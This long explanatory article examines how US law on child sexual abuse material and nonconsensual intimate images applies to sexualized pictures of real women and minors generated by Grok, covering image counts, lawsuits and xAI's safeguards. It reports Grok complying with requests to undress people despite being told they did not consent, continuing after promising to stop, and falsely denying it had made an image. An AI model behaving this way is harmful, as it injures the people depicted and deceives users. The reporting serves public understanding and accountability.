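# How US law on child sexual abuse material and intimate images applies to pictures generated by Grok

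## What Grok produced and how the images came about

Grok is an AI chatbot from xAI, a company Elon Musk founded in 2023. It answers questions, generates pictures from written descriptions and alters photographs that users supply. It is available on its own website and app, and on X, the social network called Twitter until 2023, where Grok has a public account that any user can address. From late December 2025 to mid-January 2026, X users sent that account large numbers of requests to alter photographs of real women and children by undressing them or putting them in bikinis and sexual poses. In a great many cases, Grok generated the picture and the account posted it publicly.

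Nudification, the use of software to make an ordinary photo of a real person appear nude or sexual, predates Grok. Earlier tools were mostly on niche websites and Telegram channels and required some effort or payment, as Reuters noted in *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026). On X, a user could request an image by typing one line, and Grok's result appeared directly under the pictured person's own post.

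Regulators in several countries opened investigations. Some of the people pictured sued, and US states later sued too. US law has no single rule for deciding who is legally responsible for such a picture, whether the user who requested it, the company whose model made it, or the platform that showed it. Much depends on what the picture shows, whether the person in it is real, how old that person is, and what each party did to make or spread it.

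### Who owns Grok and X

Musk bought Twitter in 2022, and in March 2025 xAI acquired X Corp., which runs the network. One corporate group therefore both made the model and ran the platform when the images appeared. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, and the AI business took the name SpaceXAI in July (Moon, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026). In October, after President Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", Musk said the name would change again, to SpaceXSI, according to Chu's *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (2026). The older names are still the clearest, with xAI for the company that makes Grok and X for the network.

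These companies are legally separate even though they share an owner. A court considers each defendant's own conduct, and a parent company is not ordinarily liable for a subsidiary's conduct merely because it owns the subsidiary. Plaintiffs therefore tend to name several companies. When Oregon sued in November 2026, it named SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp., SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, X Corp. and Space Exploration Technologies Corp., as Silverman (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*. SpaceX had already told prospective shareholders that inquiries into sexually abusive AI images could lead to lawsuits and the loss of access to some markets, according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026).

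### How a request became a picture

In the typical case, a user asked Grok to alter a photograph of someone else. A musician in Rio de Janeiro posted a picture of herself in a red dress just before midnight on New Year's Eve. The next day she saw notifications that strangers were asking Grok to strip her down to a bikini. Reuters reported that nearly naked pictures of her were soon circulating on X.

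A user replies to a post that contains a photo, tags @grok and types the change they want. The photo and text go to xAI's image model, which generates a new picture from both. The face and pose can stay close to the original, but the model has no information about the body under the clothes, so that part of the picture is made up. The @Grok account then posts the result as a public reply. The user makes the request and points to the photo, but never has to upload or even possess the finished image.

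The person in the photo seldom had any part in making these images. For *Grok Unleashed* (2026), Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok between December 25 and January 1. In 97.5 percent of the mentions that were replies, the person addressing Grok had not written the original post. That figure covers every kind of mention, including ordinary questions. At least a quarter of all the mentions asked for an image.

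A company can filter both the requests its image generator receives and the images it produces. xAI's spokesperson said in November 2026 that classifiers screen every prompt before Grok generates an image and check every output afterwards. Silverman reports that Oregon alleges Grok lacked adequate filtering of either kind. No court has yet decided that dispute, but there is outside evidence for the period of the flood. AI Forensics reports in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) that plain requests were enough, without users having to circumvent anything.

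A picture made on Grok's own website or app stays private unless the user who requested it shares it. In August 2025 xAI added a "Spicy" mode there for adult content, including full nudity. Wired, cited by AI Forensics, reported that the material users made there with Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator, was far more explicit than what @Grok posted on X. AI Forensics also examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that most of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. It suspected that some of the people shown were minors. AI Forensics does not explain how it chose those conversations, so the proportion is weak evidence about private use in general.

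Images can also be made with xAI's technology outside Grok and X. OPB's *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (2026) describes a lawsuit filed in March 2026, alleging that the perpetrator used another company's app that ran on xAI's technology. If the allegation is right, xAI supplied the model but did not deal with the user or display the images.

### From the first cases to June 2026

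Pictures of women that Grok had altered to show them in bikinis or lingerie began to appear in May 2025. That August, child safety and watchdog groups warned xAI in a letter that its image generator could easily become a nudification tool. The practice grew through December. On December 29, X gave users a feature for altering real photos, according to Newswav. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and use rose sharply. Grok generated more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from December 31, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before, as Conger, Freedman and Thompson reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026).

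X first responded by limiting image generation through the @Grok account to paying subscribers on January 8 or 9 (sources differ). Volume dropped sharply. People without a subscription could still edit images by other means, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026). By AI Forensics' count, verified users made 22 percent of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards.

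On January 14, X went further and announced three measures:

- The @Grok account would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. This applied to paying subscribers too, as DW reported.
- All other image creation and editing through that account would stay behind the paywall, according to TechSpot (2026).
- X would block users of Grok and X from generating images of people in bikinis, underwear and similar attire, but only in places where such images are illegal, Channels TV (2026) reported.

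Under the last measure, what Grok will produce for a user depends on what the law in that user's location prohibits.

The share of Grok's public images that showed people in minimal attire fell from about half in AI Forensics' late December sample to below 10 percent by January 13 and 14. The second measurement coincides with the announcement, so part of the fall must have come from earlier, unannounced changes or from the paywall. Conger and colleagues found that the account now largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece bathing suits, and that the new limits did not apply to Grok's app or website.

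Reuters then tested what Grok would produce privately. Gairola (2026), *Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized Images Despite X's Promised Curbs*, reports that nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded fully clothed photos of themselves or colleagues. They told the chatbot that the person in the photo did not consent, was vulnerable, or would feel humiliated. Grok often produced sexualized images anyway, according to Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images* reports that it did so for 45 of 55 prompts in a first round and 29 of 43 in a second. The reporters set out to find failures, so these are not rates for ordinary use, but they show that telling Grok a person did not consent was not enough to stop it.

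According to PC Gamer, Musk said in March 2026 that Grok Imagine allows whatever an R-rated movie allows. By March 19, xAI had put Imagine behind a paywall on the website and app as well. Three months later, reporters were still finding sexualized fakes of famous women hosted by Grok. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* described an Imagine video on X that showed Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, dancing in a bikini. She had sued xAI over such images in January.

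### How many images there were

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X between December 29 and January 8. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualized, and 101 of those appeared to show children. Scaled up, that gives 3,002,712 sexualized images and 23,338 of likely children, according to the table reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Sampling error hardly affects the larger estimate. The smaller one is based on only 101 pictures, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age would add to the uncertainty.

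The New York Times made its own, more cautious estimate. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 of Grok's posted images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41 percent of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualized imagery of women. The two teams used different methods, and both estimated well over a million sexualized images.

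The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) reports a count by Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies social media and deepfakes. Over one day, January 5 to 6, she found about 6,700 Grok images an hour that were "sexually suggestive or nudifying", compared with an average of 79 an hour on the other five leading sites for such content. Her figure is equivalent to about 160,000 images a day, and CCDH's to about 273,000. Different days and definitions may explain the gap, but it is still a good reason to treat all of these totals as orders of magnitude.

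AI Forensics looked at the days just before the peak. Bouchaud collected 20,000 images requested by about 8,500 users from December 25 to January 1, and used a Google model to classify each by apparent age, apparent gender and "minimal attire" such as underwear or a bikini. About 53 percent showed people in minimal attire. About 2 percent showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, but most of those pictures were not sexual. Going through them by hand, Bouchaud found 30 of young or very young girls and women in minimal attire, mostly bikinis or transparent clothes. Bouchaud says the collection is not exhaustive and makes no claim about images outside it.

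Reuters conducted the smallest review, but it could measure how often Grok fulfilled requests, which the others could not. It watched public requests to Grok for ten minutes on January 2 and counted 102 attempts to put people in bikinis. Grok fully complied in at least 21 cases and partly in seven more, so a little over a quarter of the attempts had some success. Ten minutes of requests is weak evidence for a general rate, and Reuters could not establish the identity or age of most of the women. Most of the requests had disappeared from X within 90 minutes, which suggests that anyone collecting posts days later would have missed some.

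These counts use different definitions of "sexualized", and an image can meet any of them without being illegal. CCDH included images of anyone in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. That definition covers a bikini picture that a woman asks Grok to make of herself, as well as a similar picture of an invented character. The statutes depend on narrower facts, such as nudity, sexual conduct, age, consent and whether a viewer could recognize the person. The 3 million figure therefore measures what Grok's account posted on X and can't be used to determine the number of victims or offenses.

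Companies report suspected child exploitation to the CyberTipline, a national clearinghouse. According to Silverman, Oregon's complaint lists 116,850 reports from xAI and X Corp. in December 2025 and 220,234 in January 2026. These figures also need care, because the reports cover suspected exploitation of every kind, including real photographs, and a rise can reflect better detection as well as more abuse. Oregon also states that nearly 30 percent of the sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still publicly accessible on X a week or more after CCDH had identified them, which is more telling about the platform's role.

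### Criminal and civil, federal and state

The government brings a criminal case to punish the defendant. The prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and the penalty can be prison. For most crimes, the prosecutor must also prove the required state of mind, meaning what the defendant knew or intended. That is straightforward for a user who typed a request but much harder for a company whose software answered it automatically.

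A civil case usually ends in a payment or a court order to do or stop something. The plaintiff only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. The plaintiff is often the injured person, but a government can also bring a civil case. Oregon's suit, for example, accuses the companies of misleading consumers and does not seek prison time for anyone. Some civil claims rest on strict liability, which applies regardless of what the defendant knew or how careful it was. Every civil case begins with a complaint, which sets out allegations that a court has not yet found to be true.

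Federal law applies throughout the country. It includes criminal statutes on child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning sexually explicit images of minors, which the statutes call "child pornography". The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 covers intimate images published without consent, and Section 230, a 1996 law, shields online services from liability for what other people post. Each state also has its own criminal code and consumer protection law, and most of the law on defective products is state law. The same picture can violate both federal and state law. Where the two conflict, federal law prevails, so a company can use Section 230 to defeat a claim under state law. The First Amendment, which protects speech, limits both federal and state law.

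### Five types of image

The law draws its lines in different places from the January counts. For legal purposes Grok's output falls into five types.

1. An adult in a bikini or underwear. Most of what @Grok posted on X during the flood seems to belong here. The people were often private individuals: only 6 percent of the images in Bouchaud's sample showed public figures.
2. An adult nude or in a sex act. When the adult is real and did not consent, this is the plainest example of a non-consensual intimate image: a nude or sexual image of a real person, authentic or fabricated, that someone made or shared without that person's consent. The evidence places more of these on Grok's website and app than on X.
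3. A real minor in a bikini or transparent clothing. Most of the 30 pictures that Bouchaud picked out by hand look like this. Transparent clothing can bring a picture close to the next type.
4. A real minor nude or in a sex act. A picture like this, made from an ordinary photo of a child, is a morphed image: an altered image in which a real, recognizable child appears to take part in sexual conduct. The Tennessee plaintiffs allege that a video of one of them looked entirely real, OPB reports. Musk said on January 14 that he knew of no naked underage images from Grok. Bouchaud, however, had already documented a public thread under a photo that an apparent teenager had posted of herself, in which @Grok fulfilled a request for an explicitly sexual scene.
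5. A photorealistic child who does not exist. Here the model has invented the whole person, and there is no individual victim to recognize.

It can be impossible to tell from a picture alone whether a child is real or invented. The researchers' software judged only how old a person looked, so the estimate of 23,000 may mix the third, fourth and fifth types and include some adults who look young. The federal definition of an identifiable minor covers a recognizable person who was under 18 in the source photo. St. Clair, now an adult, has said that users altered a photo of her as a child. A picture made from that photo still counts as one of a minor.

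## The case that xAI is the maker of the images

The people suing xAI argue that the company itself made the pictures, because its model did everything that turned an ordinary photograph into a sexual image. The fullest version is in the *Class Action Complaint* (2026) that Annika Martin, Mark Chalos, Betsy Sugar and other lawyers filed on March 16 for three Tennessee teenagers.

They describe an image model as typically starting from random visual static and refining it step by step into a picture. The user writes the request and controls none of the steps that follow. Grok may not work exactly this way. xAI called the image model it released in December 2024 "autoregressive", meaning it builds a picture piece by piece in sequence instead of refining static. The argument applies to both designs, because in each the software fills in the whole picture after the user sends the request.

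The stronger part of the argument is that the illegal images first existed on xAI's servers. The Tennessee photographs (a yearbook portrait, a Homecoming picture, a girl at the beach) were lawful when they reached the model. The plaintiffs say they became CSAM only when Grok altered them there, and that xAI then sent out the results. If so, no user ever gave xAI an illegal image. This distinguishes Grok from a website that stores what users upload, and from editing software that people run on their own computers, where the user paints in the false body by hand. The argument gives little weight to the user's request, though Grok would have made nothing without it.

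### Spicy mode, safeguards and subscriptions

The plaintiffs also say xAI chose to sell a model that would do this, and much of their evidence comes from xAI's public statements. In July 2025 an employee posted a video of a nearly nude woman and wrote that Grok Imagine had a spicy mode "that can do nudity". Musk posted a similar video on August 3. Eight days later he defended the mode as a business decision, comparing it to the contest between VHS and Betamax videotape, apparently because pornography was easier to find on VHS. In November the @Grok account posted instructions for using the mode to make adult content.

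Sophia Rios filed a second *Class Action Complaint* (2026) in San José on January 23 for a South Carolina woman. It reports that eleven days before Grok Imagine launched, a senior employee wrote on X that xAI "urgently" needed engineers and researchers for its safety team. When another user expressed surprise that xAI did safety work at all, the employee replied, "working on it".

These posts are good evidence that xAI built and advertised the ability to generate nudity, but much weaker evidence that it advertised nude pictures of real people, let alone of children. To make up for this weakness, the Tennessee plaintiffs claim that a model that can produce sexual images of adults can't be prevented from producing them of minors, and that xAI's leaders knew this. xAI did instruct Grok not to create CSAM, even of fictional children, but the plaintiffs say such an instruction will inevitably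 fail.

"Inevitably" is probably too strong. The same lawyers list output classifiers among the industry's standard safeguards, and a classifier can look for signs of youth. Still, the plaintiffs may not need to prove that prevention is impossible. It might be enough that xAI knew the failures would be frequent. The plaintiffs cite Wired's report of a researcher who reviewed 800 archived Grok Imagine links in January 2026 and found that slightly under 10 percent appeared to include CSAM. Archived links are not a random sample, so this finding is weak evidence of the overall rate, but it suggests that the failures were more than a few isolated cases.

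Both complaints quote system prompts that xAI published, which are standing instructions a model receives with each user's request. In one, xAI told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that "teenage" or "girl" does not necessarily mean underage. In another, it said there were no restrictions on adult sexual content unless other instructions specified otherwise. Although xAI can hardly dispute the wording, it can argue that the prompts are not relevant because they belong to Grok's chat models. The plaintiffs will have to show that the same instructions governed what the image generator would accept.

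The Tennessee plaintiffs overreach when they allege that xAI used none of the industry's standard safeguards. They acknowledge the instruction against CSAM, which is one of those safeguards. Rios makes the more careful allegation that xAI either did not use an image classifier or did not use one effectively. AI Forensics' finding that plain requests were enough in late December fits that allegation well.

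xAI also charges for image generation, which is included in SuperGrok at $30 a month and X Premium+ at $40 a month. Rios treats the period from December 24 to January 8, when any X user could have Grok edit pictures for free, as a free trial. When it ended, the @Grok account answered requests for sexualized edits with an invitation to subscribe and a link to the purchase page. Researchers estimated that Grok was still making 1,500 sexualized fakes an hour on January 9. xAI's subscription income is easy to prove, but nobody outside the company knows how much of it came from people who wanted these pictures. That figure would matter more for setting the size of an award than for deciding who made the images.

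### The Tennessee teenagers and the unnamed app

In early December 2025 an anonymous Instagram user warned the first plaintiff, Jane Doe 1, that someone she knew had put sexual pictures of her on Discord, a chat platform. She saw four images and a video that showed her real face with a naked body in familiar places. The same Discord server held pictures of at least 18 other girls, many of whom she recognized from school. Police arrested the man in late December and searched his phone. According to the Tennessee complaint, he had also traded her pictures in Telegram groups for sexual material showing other minors. The other two plaintiffs learned from police in February that he had made nude images of them too.

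These are morphed images of real minors, the most serious kind in the dispute. The plaintiffs say that each shows a simulated lascivious exhibition, the sexualized display that federal law counts as sexually explicit conduct. A court must decide whether they do, but the claim has some support because police told the families that the files are now in a national database of known CSAM. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the CyberTipline, manages that database.

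The connection to xAI is much less certain. Police told Jane Doe 2's mother that the man had used xAI's technology through an app on his phone. The plaintiffs do not name the app, but they allege that its owner had licensed Grok or otherwise bought access to it. They make this allegation "on information and belief", which means they have reason to suspect it but no direct knowledge of it. They also allege that xAI keeps its model on its own servers, and that every picture the app delivered must therefore have come from those servers. They describe the app as a "cut-out", a go-between that let xAI profit from illegal images while avoiding responsibility for them.

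xAI does sell access of this kind. On January 28, 2026 it announced the Grok Imagine API, a service through which other companies' software can send requests to its image and video models, and it named HeyGen and Invideo among the customers. But police had arrested the man a month earlier. He must have used some older arrangement, and the plaintiffs have not identified one. Their point about servers is plausible, since a company that gives away copies of its model has little left to sell. The suggestion that xAI set up the licensing in order to escape liability has nothing comparable behind it.

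The dates also make it harder for the plaintiffs to show what xAI knew. The man made these pictures between late July and late December 2025, before the surge of images on X peaked. The complaint quotes posts in which @Grok acknowledged altering photos of girls, and notes that an xAI engineer replied on January 1 to a user who had raised the problem. Both came too late to show what xAI knew when the man made the pictures. The August 2025 warning letter from child safety groups helps the plaintiffs more because it came early in the period when he made them.

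### Jane Doe 4, Jane Doe 5 and Stability AI

The lawyers amended the complaint in July 2026 to add two plaintiffs whose cases avoid the problem of the unnamed app. Jane Doe 4, from Wyoming, alleges that her stepfather used Grok itself. According to Lieff Cabraser, one of the plaintiffs' two law firms, he took a photo of her at 11, asleep on a couch, made roughly 7,000 sexually explicit images from it, and traded them online. A classmate's adult relative allegedly used a photo of Jane Doe 5 taken at her eighth-grade graduation, when she was 14. CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* reports that police arrested and charged the man.

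CyberScoop also reports an allegation that the stepfather picked Grok because it was less restrictive than other AI models and answered requests involving a young child. If the plaintiffs can prove this, they can link these images to xAI's decisions about safeguards, which would help them answer an argument xAI might make, that a determined abuser would have gone elsewhere. The stepfather cannot testify. He died by suicide two days after his arrest, according to CyberScoop, or two days after police searched his devices, according to Engadget's *Another woman joins lawsuit accusing Grok of generating CSAM*. No criminal trial will test the facts, so much will depend on xAI's logs and on what police recovered.

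xAI did report the case to NCMEC, in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that the report contained only the original, innocent photograph and left out every generated image, along with the internet address that would have helped police find him. Investigators then asked xAI for the missing material several times, they say, and heard nothing, which held up the investigation for weeks. If the report exists as described, it could hurt xAI in another way. A company has no reason to report a picture of a child sleeping on a couch unless something else about the account looked wrong. The report would therefore be evidence that xAI suspected this user by February, and any images Grok made for him after that date would be especially hard to defend.

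The plaintiffs say this was part of a pattern. They allege that by early 2026 NCMEC had found 90 percent of xAI's reports useless to police, because xAI had left out information about the user. But in a lawsuit against one of its own users, xAI says it made 73,604 reports to NCMEC in 2026, which led to at least 244 arrests, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). These figures neither prove nor refute the plaintiffs' claim. The ratio is low, at about one arrest for every 300 reports, but arrests lag behind reports, and several reports can concern one person.

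The amended complaint also names Stability AI, the company behind the image model Stable Diffusion. The plaintiffs allege that the company trained early versions on a dataset known to contain CSAM. They also allege that it weakened version 2.0's stricter safeguards after users complained, and that developers built "nudify" apps on the resulting model. Neither Stability AI nor xAI answered CyberScoop's request for comment.

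The claim against Stability AI differs from the claim against xAI. Stable Diffusion is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computer. When a stranger does so, Stability AI does not produce, store or deliver the picture. The plaintiffs argue that the company released a dangerous product, but they can't use the argument about servers that makes xAI look like the maker. The new claim also raises the question of whether Grok made the pictures of the original three plaintiffs. Lieff Cabraser's announcement describes one Tennessee subclass against each company and does not tie the girls' pictures to either company's model. If the app ran on something other than Grok, their claims against xAI will largely fail, whatever happens to Jane Does 4 and 5.

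### Pictures that @Grok posted itself

In the San José class action, now before Judge P. Casey Pitts, most of the pictures appeared on X under Grok's own name. The South Carolina woman who began the case posted a fully clothed photo of herself on January 2. The next morning she found that Grok had altered it to show her in a revealing bikini and posted the result. X at first refused to remove the picture. She reported it several times a day, and X took it down on the third day, after more than a hundred people had seen it. The complaint says that nothing on the picture marked it as fake and that she missed about five hours of work, without pay, while dealing with it.

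She also complained to Grok, which replied that it had not made the picture and could not generate images, then apologized. That exchange is a problem for plaintiffs in the other cases too, because it shows that Grok's statements are weak evidence, including the posts in which it said it had altered pictures of children.

Three more plaintiffs have joined the lawsuit, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. An Ohio plaintiff says Grok posted at least six altered versions of a photo over two days. A New Jersey man had posted a shirtless picture of himself and found two altered versions the next day. All three X users reported the images to X. For these three, the public posts are strong evidence that Grok made and published the pictures. But the South Carolina woman's picture shows an adult in a bikini, which many intimate-image statutes do not cover, so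 her lawyers rely on broader claims about defective products, negligence and the use of a person's likeness. One alleged defect, which applies to few other products, is that xAI gave Grok no way to delete its own posts when the person pictured asked.

The fourth plaintiff, known as South Carolina Roe, learned in February that police had arrested her father on CSAM charges. She alleges that he used Grok to alter photos of her as a minor so that she appeared to have just had sex. Nobody posted those pictures on X. They make the San José case more like the Tennessee one, although a picture that implies a past sexual act may not show sexually explicit conduct, as the federal definition requires.

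Ashley St. Clair sued in New York on January 15. Baldocchi's *Defective by Design* quotes her allegation that Grok showed her as an adult in sexually explicit poses and as a child "stripped down to a string bikini". Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026) describes the pictures, including those of her as a child, as nude. The difference matters because the federal definition of child sexual abuse material can cover a picture of a naked child but not one of a child in a bikini.

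St. Clair says she asked Grok to stop, and that Grok said it would but then made many more images of her. If she can prove this, she can show that xAI's system kept generating images of her after receiving her specific objection. xAI can answer that no employee was reading the automated account she wrote to. She also alleges that the companies retaliated by cutting off her income from X and generating more pictures. The loss of income should be easy to document, but retaliation requires that a person decided to punish her, and there is little public evidence of that.

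### The allegation that Grok trained on abuse images

In August 2026, a survivor of abuse filed a proposed class action in California federal court alleging that xAI further trains Grok on sexual images Grok has made without consent, including CSAM, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If this central claim held up, it would change the argument that xAI is the maker of the images.

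In the other suits xAI can say that its software responded automatically and that no employee saw the result. That is harder to say about training data, because a company has to collect it, store it and decide to use it. Proof that xAI had knowingly trained on CSAM would put the company in the position of someone who keeps such material deliberately. It would still hurt xAI, but much less, if an automated process had collected user content without anyone checking it.

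The allegation that illegal images were fed back into the model is so far the least supported of the major allegations. The Tennessee plaintiffs cite a September 2025 Business Insider article about workers who reviewed explicit and disturbing content for Grok. The article suggests that xAI's staff or contractors saw some of what the system handled, but it does not show that anyone fed illegal images back into the model. Only xAI's training records are likely to settle whether that happened.

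### Which claims carry the most weight

The Tennessee plaintiffs plead thirteen counts. Three are under Masha's Law, which lets victims of certain federal child exploitation crimes sue for damages. In these three, the plaintiffs accuse xAI of producing altered CSAM of identifiable minors with intent to distribute it, of distributing CSAM and of possessing it. These counts would matter most if proved, because a civil court would then have held that the company itself did what the criminal statutes forbid. But they are hard to prove, because each requires proof that xAI acted knowingly.

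Masha's Law provides for actual damages or a fixed $150,000. The plaintiffs say the class includes thousands of minors, so the fixed sum would total at least $150 million for every thousand members. In the complaint, they describe it as $150,000 per victim in one place and request it per violation in another. If each of Jane Doe 4's images counted as a separate violation, her claim alone would exceed $1 billion.

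The design defect and negligence counts may be more practical because they do not require proof that xAI committed a crime, and one of them rests on strict liability. The San José plaintiffs and St. Clair also argue that Grok is a defective product, so a ruling for any of them on that point would help the rest.

Other counts look weak:

- **Sex trafficking.** The plaintiffs say xAI profited from a trafficking venture, and they treat the making and trading of the images as "commercial sex acts". But the man altered photographs, and nobody alleges that the Tennessee girls took part in any sexual act.
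- **Right of publicity.** California gives people at least $750 when a business uses their likeness to sell something without consent. xAI did not put the Tennessee girls in an advertisement, and their pictures circulated in private trading groups. The San José plaintiffs have a better version of this claim, because anyone on X could see what Grok had done with their photos.
- **Negligent undertaking.** The teenagers say they relied on xAI to take reasonable care. It is hard to see how, when they had no dealings with the company.
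- **Manufacturing defect.** The San José plaintiffs plead this only as a fallback. It sits badly with their main case, which is that Grok did what xAI had designed it to do.

### Where the suits stand

The reported rulings in the four cases so far concern where the cases will proceed, whether they should be paused, and whether the plaintiffs may stay anonymous. None decides a motion to dismiss, which is a request to throw out a claim because it would fail even if every alleged fact were true. None finds that xAI is legally the maker of an image.

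Judge Pitts allowed all four San José plaintiffs to use pseudonyms on July 30, 2026. xAI had argued that anonymity would make witness interviews harder, raise its costs and keep the public from knowing who was suing. It had also filed a motion to make South Carolina Roe use her real name. According to internetcases' *Nudified deepfake victims in suit against xAI can remain anonymous*, the court found the plaintiffs' fear of retaliation reasonable because harassment campaigns had commonly followed public criticism of Grok's deepfakes. It noted that people who learned the plaintiffs' names could use Grok to make more images of them or look for the existing ones. xAI may still learn who they are during the exchange of evidence, and the judge left open whether they must use their full names at trial. He accepted that the plaintiffs face a serious risk but did not decide whether xAI is liable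 for the pictures.

xAI later asked Pitts to overturn the decision on pseudonyms, and he refused. It also asked him to pause the case during related criminal proceedings, or else to send it to Texas. He rejected both requests in late September, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports, so the San José case continues in California.

St. Clair has had less success. In January, a federal judge in New York denied her request for an emergency order against xAI, but told the company to explain why he should not grant her relief. In July, he refused to delay the transfer of her case to Texas while she asked an appeals court to intervene, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026). xAI has sued her in Texas for bringing her case in New York, and in August it asked the Texas court to let that suit proceed,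 according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

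## The case that the users are responsible

xAI's position is that whoever asks Grok for an illegal picture is the offender. On January 3, 2026, X's safety team warned that people who prompted Grok for illegal content could lose their accounts and face legal consequences, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). Musk wrote on January 6 that they would "suffer the same consequences" as people who upload such content, as Maruf (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*.

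In this comparison, the Grok user is like someone who uploads CSAM to a website, even though the picture did not exist until Grok made it.

The argument is strongest for a tool with many ordinary uses. Most of what an image generator can make is harmless, and the software does not choose a victim. The user finds the photo, often knows the person in it, types the request and decides whether to keep or trade the result. The user is also typically the only person who considered that picture. People have made fake nudes with photo-editing software for decades, and the blame has generally fallen on them rather than on the software's publisher. Courts apply a related "neutral tool" test under Section 230.

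Some of xAI's critics accept part of this argument. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, who is scathing about the company, writes that he has long thought users rather than the platform should be liable for their own violations. xAI has not changed its position. When Virginia and Oregon sued in November, it blamed "bad actors" for misusing Grok and called for their prosecution, according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026).

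### The suit against Terry Harwood

On July 14, 2026, xAI sued one of its users, Terry Harwood, in federal court in Texas. This is apparently the first time an AI company has sued a user over what its system produced, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. Police had already arrested Harwood and three other men on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Those charges are separate from xAI's suit, and no court has found that he did what xAI alleges.

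In its complaint, xAI says Harwood opened several accounts, gave Grok ordinary photographs of adults and children, and then used "misleading prompts" to get around its safeguards and obtain sexually explicit pictures. The company calls this "a calculated scheme", Quartz (2026) reports.

The legal claim is breach of contract. xAI's terms of service and acceptable use policy forbid:

- violating a person's privacy or right of publicity;
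- undressing real people, or altering their likeness to show them in an intimate or sexual context;
- showing a person's likeness in a pornographic manner;
- sexualizing or exploiting children.

A breach of xAI's terms is much easier to prove than a crime. xAI has to show that Harwood agreed to the terms, broke them and caused it some loss. PPC Land (2026) reports that a new version of the terms took effect on April 10, 2026, after his arrest, so xAI will also have to show that the prohibitions it relies on were in force when he used Grok.

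xAI wants a declaration that Harwood broke the terms, an unspecified sum in damages and a permanent ban on his using Grok. It also wants him to cover its costs if his victims sue. For this it relies on an indemnity clause, a promise by one party to a contract to pay for claims that others bring against the other party. Under xAI's clause, users must cover "any and all claims" related to their use of Grok or the pictures it makes for them, including lawyers' fees. If a victim sued xAI over one of Harwood's pictures and won, Harwood would have to repay the company.

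Techdirt found no sign in July that any of his alleged victims had sued xAI, so the demand may be for costs that have not yet arisen. He probably could not pay large ones either. Musk's companies have set aside over half a billion dollars for possible litigation losses on Grok and other claims, according to a 2026 court brief by the Minnesota Attorney General.

The wording of the clause may cause xAI more trouble. If Texas law governs the contract, the clause has to meet the rule in *Ethyl Corp. v. Daniel Construction* (1987). The Texas Supreme Court held there that a promise to cover another party's own negligence is enforceable only if the contract states it expressly. Texas courts later extended the rule to strict liability. The passage xAI quotes in its complaint is very broad, but it does not mention negligence or strict liability on xAI's part, which are two of the main claims victims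 are bringing against the company.

Even a complete win for xAI on its indemnity claim would not establish that users alone are responsible. An indemnity only matters when someone else has a claim against xAI. It determines who bears the cost after xAI has paid the victim or its own lawyers.

Masnick worries instead that xAI could use its reasoning against anyone who broke any of its terms, because that reasoning does not depend on Harwood having committed a crime. The case went to Judge Reed O'Connor, and no ruling has been reported so far.

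### The enforcement figures

xAI also uses the complaint to argue that it enforces its rules. This is the source of its figures of 73,604 reports to NCMEC and at least 244 arrests in 2026, and it adds that it suspended 52,222 accounts.

xAI's arrest figure is the most impressive of these numbers. In 2024, X made 686,176 reports, according to Ars Technica's *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue*, and X's head of safety said that 309 of them had led to arrests. That is about one report in 2,200, compared with one in 300 for xAI. The comparison is rough because X finds most of its CSAM by automatically matching known files, which produces reports in bulk. Still, it suggests that xAI's reports are of some use to police, despite the plaintiffs' complaints about their quality.

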